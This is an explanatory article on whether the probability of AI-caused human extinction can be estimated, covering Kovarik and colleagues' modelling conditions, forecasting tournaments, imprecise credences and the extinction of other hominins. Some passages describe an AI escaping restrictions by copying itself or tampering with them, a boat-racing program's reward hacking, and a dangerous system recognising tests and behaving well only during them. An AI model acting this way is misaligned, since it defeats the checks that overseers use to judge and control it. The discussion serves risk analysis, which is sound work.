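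One reader objected that this replaces the question of extinction with the question of loss of control. He had a point, since the Netherlands lost its independence in 1940 but most of its people survived. Control would make extinction easier without making it likely. The study's more serious problem is its first requirement, that the machine have an objective of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. But in the usual argument, the machine kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, so it doesn't need that objective.

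### Models and experiments

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines whether science can settle if AI will cause human extinction, without taking a position on whether it will. It discusses the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. Nobody should test this directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI too, which would add to the danger if the danger is real.

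The alternative is theory, so Kovarik and colleagues list what a mathematical model would need in order to be informative about the standard argument for extinction. They illustrate the approach with a rocket. If someone says that it will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot show whether he is right. A model of extinction by AI would similarly have to meet these conditions:

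- its designers have at least tried to represent the real world accurately;
- things like "human" and "harm" are built up from simpler parts instead of being basic items in the model;
- the AI can take apart or alter almost anything in its surroundings;
- some outcomes represent the extinction of humanity;
- the AI has some way round the restrictions on it, for instance by copying itself, acting through others, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.

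The boat-racing game in which OpenAI's program drove in circles partly meets the last condition, because the designers had not expected that behavior. But nothing in the game represents human extinction, so no result from it could confirm or refute the hypothesis.

For a rigorous proof, the model must also be simple enough for excellent mathematicians to work out the AI's best strategy. Chess-like puzzles and some forms of poker are simple enough but leave out nearly everything on the list, while the real world, which includes all of it, is far too complicated. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the danger, if there is one, may therefore be "invisible" to current scientific methods. AI systems that can prove hard theorems may narrow the gap between solvable models and the real world, but a computer-checked proof guards only against errors of calculation. Someone still has to define what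 counts as a living human, and the proof will hold only for that definition.

This difficulty is as much a problem for people confident of extinction as for people confident of survival. If no available model can represent the danger properly, none can show that the danger is large.

Experiments on weaker systems can still change a reasonable person's credence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a planned AI system would kill everyone. Developers test a restricted version that cannot do much harm. A safe system would always pass the test, and a dangerous one would pass 20% of the time. If the system passes, her probability falls to

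(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%

Five such tests would lower it to about 1 in 28,000 if a dangerous system's chance of passing each one did not depend on whether it passed the others. But a system that can recognize one test and behave well during it can probably recognize others. If there is a 1% chance that a dangerous system would recognize every test the developers could devise, her probability will never fall below about 0.1%, however many tests the system passes.

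## How far forecasts close to zero can be trusted

When no calculation or experiment can settle a question, people rely on the judgment of good forecasters. Some of the best have put the probability of human extinction by AI well below 1%. How reassuring these forecasts are depends partly on how often events happen after people have called them impossible or nearly impossible.

### When people are almost certain

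A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments testing the calibration of people who were almost sure of an answer. Participants chose between two answers to a factual question, such as which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and then gave odds that they were right. At odds of 1,000 to 1 they should have been wrong about once in a thousand answers, but they were wrong more than one time in ten. Even at a million to one they were wrong several times in a hundred, and many were willing to bet money on their odds.

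The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that people are relatively overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence.

Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. They usually assigned probabilities to three outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that outcomes the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of those they had called certain or nearly certain did not happen. These results give reason to doubt both Andreessen's zero and Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

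Tetlock's 15% figure depends partly on how likely the outcomes were to begin with, so extinction doesn't necessarily have a 15% chance when an expert rules it out. Suppose Tetlock's three outcomes were equally common, so that each started with a probability of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. Outcomes that experts called impossible happened 15% of the time, which is odds of about 1 to 5.7. The expert's opinion therefore cut the odds by a factor of only 2.8. The same factor would lower a probability of 50% to 26%, and one in a million to about one in 2.8 million. If experts on extinction are no better than Tetlock's, a person's credence after hearing them will depend mostly on what it was before.

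Near-zero forecasts of human extinction could be more or less reliable than the forecasts of Tetlock's experts. Researchers choose questions on which people might plausibly go wrong and leave out those with obvious answers, so the 15% of "impossible" events that happened in Tetlock's study overstates how often such events happen in general. But a forecaster who wrongly gives extinction a probability of zero can't learn from the mistake, as Tetlock's experts could, so she lacks the feedback that seems to keep oddsmakers and weather forecasters well calibrated.

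### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with Tetlock among the organizers. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, then worked in teams and could earn money for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same in a smaller study the year after the tournament.

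For AI, "extinction" meant that AI either killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters' median for this happening by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, stress how widely people disagreed within each group as well:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
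|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to see on the graph | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Seven of the 163 answers to this question were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. The lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion. For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million.

Many of those who gave low figures argued that the last few thousand people would be very hard to kill. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 belong to tribes that have no contact with the outside world. A machine seeking resources would be unlikely to search every small island. The argument is good, but the superforecasters' low figures depend on it less than one might expect. Their median probability for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%. A forecaster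 who gave both this median and their median for extinction would expect more than one in six such catastrophes to end in extinction.

Nobody can pay a prize for a correct forecast of extinction, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The participants who were best at this tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. That would be evidence for the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants can now easily copy the published medians.

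The experts' 3% is also open to doubt. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as one of the greatest dangers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously. Some participants also complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

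A survey of the public gives the strongest reason to doubt very small figures. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the organizers asked for percentages. The median was one in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of rarer events. One of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but he expected superforecasters to be less susceptible because they work with probabilities regularly. He is probably right, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker in superforecasters, it would still change their answers by a factor of several hundred.

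The organizers wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. Asking people for a probability of extinction may therefore change their estimate, and nobody knows how to correct for this.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated the progress of AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests:

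| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in AI contributed to all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result. Any single row favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

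The Olympiad result needs a further caution, because a question about when something will happen can be answered "yes" at any time but "no" only at its deadline. Anyone who checks early will therefore find too many events that came sooner than expected. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this with 100,000 simulated events and an imaginary forecaster who knows the exact probability of each, yet whose forecasts look too low until every deadline has passed. The other three questions asked for scores rather than dates, and their averages were 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30.0% for the experts, so the gap between the two groups does not depend on the Olympiad.

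Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors about AI. The median superforecaster expected the carbon-removal machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

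Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that always predicted no change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust by seeing who did well on the short-range questions, but the correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of extinction was close to zero. The follow-up therefore removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, that superforecasters might be better at forecasting. It doesn't show that 0.38% was too low.

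Even a record of accuracy would be weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the 50% questions gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% questions, gets a better score of about 0.10 (lower is better).

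The surprises about AI mainly concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, which was only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Even if the benchmark results had convinced every superforecaster that such AI was certain to arrive by 2070, their median would probably have risen only about fourfold. Most of the remaining gap between the two groups is about what the AI would do, and no question resolved so far has tested that.

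### Newer figures

The AI-run forecasts that Harford describes come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project that also involves Tetlock. The programs forecast disasters caused by AI, from those that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds to those that kill a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters happen often enough for people to check the forecasts, and a program that predicts those well may deserve more trust on the larger ones.

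The programs' figure of under 5% for about a billion deaths by 2050 is also an upper limit on the probability of extinction by then. It is incompatible with Hubinger's estimate, but compatible with any probability of extinction below 5%, including zero.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had become as good at forecasting as superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions part of the evidence. On some questions the forecasters were shown the current price on a betting market, and 442 of them did worse than they would have by copying it, while none did reliably better. But if the AI models are as good as superforecasters, they presumably share the superforecasters' main difficulty, which is that success on short-range questions doesn't predict who is right about extinction.

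The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also surveys experts about a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI improves slowly, and at 1% by 2030 if it improves rapidly. As with AIRO, these figures are upper limits on the probability of extinction, not estimates of it.

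Another problem is that a forecast may answer too narrow a question to be useful. In 2024, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, because a machine met the question's definition if it did well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was so narrow that the answer was almost useless for policy. Although people can forecast exam results with some confidence, those forecasts are little help in judging whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

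### Whether any number is justified

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can reason from past cases, as a car insurer does, but needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Changing the class might alter an estimate for a driver by 20%. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate the chance of building a superintelligence or losing control of it.

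A forecaster can deduce the probability of an event from a theory. Scientists do this for large asteroid impacts, because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Extinction by AI would depend on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

A forecaster who relies on her own judgment must give other people some reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor show that her track record could help little. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better, we would need about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold throughout her career without anyone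 detecting it from her scores.

These are strong arguments against treating 10% as a measurement, but they apply equally to zero, as do the other complaints about p(doom). No reference class or theory shows that people would survive superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the probability is zero. When the head of an American regulator called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their own limit at about one in 7,000. They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, such as that people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. They defend leaving out the reasons why estimates might be too low by arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restricting others have to justify those estimates. That may be a fair rule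 for governments, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

In the autumn of 2026, critics made similar points more bluntly. Shendruk argues that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one. In the tournament, median forecasts on short-range questions were much more accurate than those of individuals, which is some evidence against this as a general claim. But taking a median removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so if all the forecasters lean the same way, their median will too.

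Harford objects instead that even an accurate number can be unhelpful. He tells of a company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two people might agree on a 1% chance of extinction and still disagree about what would cause it.

There are two decent arguments for still giving numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, studied several hundred thousand geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to vaguer categories made them less accurate. He told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. So forecasters can sometimes tell one small probability from another, at least where there are past cases to learn from. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's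 organizers, makes a more modest claim in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and he wants a similar record for existential risk so that people can see how opinions change. Such a record would be useful even if all the figures were too high or too low.

### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

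A person who accepts that no probability is justified might then act as though the probability were zero. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) named this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, in which someone concludes that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen.

He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen (2023) had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, and called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. He also suspected that the pessimists' case was persuasive partly because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would hold together.

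Alexander's summary is not entirely fair to Cowen, who did not say that AI was safe. He supported work on alignment and had helped to pay for some of it. He favored going ahead because he thought the quiet decades Americans had been used to were ending anyway, so stopping AI would not bring back a safe and familiar world. If every option is uncertain, uncertainty alone is not a reason to avoid one of them. This is a respectable argument, but it requires some comparison of the dangers on each side. Cowen made one when he predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, a prediction that a complete agnostic could not make.

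Alexander considers three ways that uncertainty might lead to a low probability, and tests each on a hypothetical case in which a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

- Things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume that this one won't. But nobody has met such a ship before, and the answer depends on which past events one compares it with. No invention has ever killed everyone, whereas new human species have, in his telling, repeatedly wiped out their predecessors.
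- There are a hundred things that might happen, and extinction is just one of them, so its probability is 1%. But anyone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred peaceful reasons for the visit.
- Nobody can prove that the aliens will kill us, so the probability is zero. Alexander answers this with the early weeks of Covid-19, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied whether it could.

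Cowen's words fit the second of these best, and the objection to it is sound. Any detailed scenario is unlikely, including those in which humanity survives, so we can't infer the total probability of all the scenarios in which everyone dies from the fact that each one is unlikely.

Alexander also complains that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. Tetlock has made the same complaint about "a distinct possibility", which he has known to mean anything from 20% to 80%, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. A writer who uses such a vague phrase can deny having said zero while leaving readers with an estimate close to zero.

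Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance makes the mistake he found in Cowen. It counts the possibilities, so the answer depends on how one divides them up. Alexander says that someone who has no idea whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knows nothing about what a superintelligence would do should then give 50% to extinction, 50% to a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and 50% to a future in which people stay in charge. At most one of these can happen, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150%.

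### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a person with very poor evidence should have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as every figure from 0.1% to 10%, rather than a single one. If a ticket pays £1 when some event happens, a person with that credence in the event would buy the ticket for less than 0.1 pence and sell it for more than 10 pence. She need not do either at prices in between.

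When she gets new evidence, she applies Bayes' rule to every figure in the range. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would change a range of 0.1% to 10% into about 50% to 99%, taking her from hardly any opinion to thinking the claim at least as likely as not.

If her range had started at zero, evidence could have raised the top of the range but not the bottom, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of zero. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Leaving out zero does not solve the problem if the range still includes every positive number, however small, because some of those numbers will always be too small for the evidence to raise noticeably, however much of it there is.

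To learn from evidence, she needs a definite lowest figure above zero, such as one in a billion. But then she must defend one in a billion against one in a million, which is the sort of choice she adopted a range to avoid. Some theorists would let her keep zero at first and later discard any figure that had made the evidence look very improbable. That works, but only because she replaces her zero instead of updating it.

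People may want to include zero in the range because they think extinction by superintelligence might be impossible for some undiscovered reason. They can allow for this without assigning extinction a credence of zero. Suppose a person finds three accounts of the world equally plausible, and the chance of extinction is zero on the first, 0.1% on the second, and 10% on the third. Her credence in extinction is the average of the three chances, about 3.4%.

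Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that when people state a belief, they may intuitively mean something closer to the median of such a spread than to its average. In this example the median is 0.1%. If two of the three accounts had put the chance at zero, the median would be zero and the average still about 3.3%. Someone could then sincerely say "zero" while believing there was a one-in-three chance that the risk was 10%. If she had to bet on the outcome, she would have to use the average.

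## What happened to the other human species

The historical argument against a probability of zero concerns the other hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Several were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, and all of them are now extinct.

### Six other kinds of human

At least six other kinds of human lived within the last 300,000 years. In the table and below, "modern humans" means *Homo sapiens*, as in most of the research.

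| Hominin | Where | Last known date | Contact with modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe, western and central Asia | about 40,000 years ago | Shown by DNA |
| Denisovans | Asia | between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago | Shown by DNA |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | about 50,000 years ago | Possible, not shown |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon, Philippines | over 50,000 years ago, poorly dated | Unknown |
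| *Homo erectus* | Java, for the latest fossils | about 110,000 years ago | Unknown |
| *Homo naledi* | South Africa | about 240,000 years ago | Unknown |

A species' last known date is the age of its youngest known remains, and the species may have survived long after it. The gap is probably small for Neanderthals, because archaeologists have remains of hundreds of them, from Portugal to Siberia. It could be larger for *Homo naledi*, whose known fossils all come from one cave system, and for *Homo luzonensis*, whose known fossils all come from one cave.

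*Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) estimated that, after allowing for missing fossils, hominin species died out an average of 150,000 to 270,000 years later than their youngest fossils suggest. An extra 150,000 years would have given *Homo erectus* and *Homo naledi* plenty of time to meet modern humans. But the same method dates the last Neanderthals to about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years later than archaeologists do, so its dates for any single species are unreliable.

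### The last Neanderthals

Most of the evidence about causes concerns the Neanderthals. They had lived in Europe and western Asia since at least 430,000 years ago, but never in large numbers. The estimates collected in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) run from 5,000 to 150,000 people across their whole range.

Neanderthals had come close to disappearing before. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. It found that 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Most older lineages had vanished, apparently during a long cold period. The survivors spread across Europe again, but their numbers fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago and reached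 a minimum around 42,000 years ago. These dates are approximate because mitochondrial DNA is only a small part of the genome.

Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago. The Neanderthals' final decline began within a few thousand years of this arrival, which is the main reason to suspect that modern humans contributed to it.

### Climate and competition

The Neanderthals had already survived conditions similar to those in which they died out. According to *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024), the area with a climate that suited them was about as small when they disappeared as it had been around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. For a long time, many researchers had blamed their disappearance on the climate of the last ice age, which could change abruptly.

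In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, the climate scientist Timmermann (2020) used a computer to simulate Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a map, competing for food and interbreeding as the climate changed. He varied the settings to see which ones produced a realistic extinction. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but was not a major cause overall. The extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at living off scarce food.

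In a statement from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann called this "the first major extinction caused by our own species". His simulation doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that a large advantage in finding food would explain the disappearance, but not that modern humans had that advantage.

The archaeological evidence for such an advantage is mixed. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) reconstructed the environments that Neanderthals and modern humans used and found them similar, as one would expect if the two were competing. But *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed claims that modern humans had advantages such as better weapons and hunting methods, and concluded that the two groups' archaeological records did not differ enough to explain the Neanderthals' extinction.

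A small disadvantage might drive a species extinct and still be hard to see in its stone tools. If a population of 50,000 shrinks by 0.2% a year, it falls below one person in about 5,400 years. In a band of 25 people, that rate is a net loss of one person every 20 years, which the band might not have noticed.

### Violence and disease

Archaeologists have not found a site where modern humans massacred Neanderthals. At Goyet in Belgium, somebody butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals, but nobody has shown that modern humans did it. Small-scale killings would leave few traces after 40,000 years, so the lack of evidence does not rule them out.

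Modern humans may also have carried diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity, as Europeans later did in the Americas. This is hard to test, because most infections leave no mark on bone. *Living on the edge* (2019), which models Neanderthal populations, suggests that disease or violence could have destroyed local groups but that neither explains losses across the Neanderthals' whole range. In its model, a lasting fall of less than 4% in younger women's fertility could have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

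### Small populations

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any rivals. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that the result could not depend on any inferiority to modern humans. They started with populations of between 50 and 5,000 and added three dangers that biologists know from endangered animals:

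- inbreeding, which makes harmful inherited conditions more common;
- Allee effects, in which births fall because people in a sparse population struggle to find partners, or helpers for hunting and childcare;
- chance, such as a run of early deaths or a generation with too few girls.

Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

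1/3 × N/(N + A)

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the Allee effect. When A is zero, each woman has a child every three years on average. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten simulations, each covering 10,000 years, once A reached about 300. At that level the gap between births is about four years, and averages among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. So a change that would look quite ordinary could have been fatal. But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, and the model shows only that they could have died out without competition.

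Bad luck alone does not explain the timing very well. Neanderthals had lived in small populations for nearly 400,000 years. If the yearly risk was constant and bad luck would have ended them after 400,000 years on average, the chance of this happening in the 7,000 years after modern humans reached northwestern Europe would be under 2%. Vaesen and his co-authors accept that modern humans may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them, which would have made all three dangers worse.

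Inbreeding now seems a less likely cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* (2019) presented abnormal bones from a Spanish cave as evidence of inbreeding, and some Neanderthals from Siberia had closely related parents. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026), Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues describe DNA they recovered from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. The one genome they could read in full detail showed no recent mating between close relatives, and harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones.

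These groups also seem to have been well connected, which makes it less likely that isolation caused their extinction in that region. Several outside specialists told Science Media Centre Spain that other regions may have been different. One of them, Antonio Rosas, thinks the most likely explanation combines low numbers, fragmented territory, a changing environment and contact with modern humans.

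### What specialists believe

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers, most of them specialists in the period, to rate how much each factor had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, from 0 to 6. These are some of the average ratings:

| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population | 4.4 |
| Climate | 3.2 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.2 |
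| Inbreeding | 3.1 |
| Epidemics | 2.8 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.6 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.2 |
| Anatomical advantages of modern humans | 1.5 |

The researchers rated small populations highest as an explanation and disagreed much more about competition. On average, they gave little weight to the idea that modern humans outlasted the other human species because they were more intelligent.

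The survey does not rule out that modern humans were responsible. The Neanderthals' small population explains why they were vulnerable, but something else may have finally wiped them out. The questionnaire counted epidemics as an environmental factor, although modern humans may have brought them, and it had no separate question about violence. Only 29% of the specialists emailed took part, and they answered in 2020, before the recent work on late Neanderthal DNA.

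Some researchers had accused their opponents of basing their views of Neanderthals on politics. To test this, the survey included questions about attitudes to social hierarchy and to animals. It found no meaningful connection between those attitudes and the answers about extinction.

### Interbreeding and the word "extinct"

Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals have living descendants. Modern humans may therefore have absorbed the Neanderthals rather than replacing them. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes how repeated small immigrations could have done this. Each arrival would have made the local population a little less Neanderthal, until no distinct group was left, without anyone having to die early.

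If this had been the main cause, many late Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16 Neanderthals with suitable DNA from the species' last 10,000 years or so. But all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

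The children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among modern humans. The geneticist Carles Lalueza-Fox suggested to Live Science that modern humans accepted such children and Neanderthals did not. If he is right, interbreeding could have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction by taking births away from groups that needed every one to survive.

Biologists call a species extinct when it has no living members, even if some of its genes survive in another species. The Neanderthals are extinct in this sense. The death of every human would be a more complete ending, because it would leave no descendants.

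The last Neanderthals of Belgium and France may have contributed little or nothing to the DNA of living people. The Neanderthal DNA that people carry today is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of one from Goyet, in Belgium. Several of the earliest modern humans in Europe also left few or no living descendants, so belonging to *Homo sapiens* did not guarantee survival either.

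### Competition among earlier humans

Van Holstein and Foley looked for signs of competition across the whole hominin record. They combined 385 fossil finds from several databases and tested whether species appeared or died out at different rates when more species were alive. If species compete for limited food and space, extinctions should become more frequent as the number of species rises.

In the genus *Homo* they found the opposite, with extinctions most frequent when few species were alive. As far as they know, nobody has reported this pattern in any other group of animals or plants. They suggest that a single inventive species may have replaced several others at about the same time, as *Homo erectus* might have done to earlier humans and *Homo sapiens* to later ones. The number of species would then have been falling while extinctions were frequent.

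A change in climate that killed several species at once would leave the same pattern. Van Holstein and Foley doubt that climate alone explains the pattern, because the estimated extinctions did not all coincide with one cold period. But they did not include climate in their models, so they cannot rule it out.

The evidence for the pattern is also weaker than it first appears. The main analysis covers only seven species of *Homo*. With a correction for missing fossils, the probability of the pattern is above 99%, but the same correction moves the last Neanderthals to 10,000 years ago. With the published dates, the probability is 77%.

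### "We killed them all"

The arrival of modern humans probably contributed to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. The evidence does not show that killing was the main way this happened, although people often say that our ancestors killed off the other human species.

*Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall with a very small brain, is the next most suggestive case. Its remains at Liang Bua, a cave on Flores, date from about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago, according to *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* (2025). Between 50,000 and 47,000 years ago, toolmakers at the cave began to prefer a different kind of stone. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) links this change to the replacement of *Homo floresiensis* by modern humans. A pygmy elephant and a giant stork disappeared at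 about the same time.

However, volcanic debris separates the older layers from the newer ones, and no find shows the two species together. In July 2026, *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* reported that *Homo floresiensis* probably scavenged elephant carcasses after Komodo dragons had eaten the best parts, and found no sign that it used fire. If it depended on those carcasses, losing the elephants would have hurt it badly, whatever killed them.

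Modern humans met the Denisovans, because people in Oceania carry Denisovan DNA, but nobody knows why the Denisovans died out. There is no evidence that modern humans ever met *Homo erectus*, *Homo luzonensis* or *Homo naledi*. Alexander's statement that new human species repeatedly wiped out their predecessors may be right, but so far only one case supports it fairly well, and the causes of several other extinctions are unknown.

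### How long humans have already survived

*Homo sapiens* has lasted for at least 200,000 years, and perhaps more than 300,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The limit covers every natural hazard, even unknown ones, because our ancestors had to survive them all.

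If the risk of extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

A species with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would have about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so it is very hard to believe that natural hazards are that dangerous. The upper limit we set on the yearly risk depends on how improbable a run of luck we allow. The table shows the highest yearly risks that would have given our ancestors at least a 10% chance, and at least a one in a million chance, of surviving that long.

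| Record of survival | 10% chance of surviving | One in a million chance | Risk per century at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.12% |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, earlier fossils) | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year | 0.07% |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year | 0.01% |

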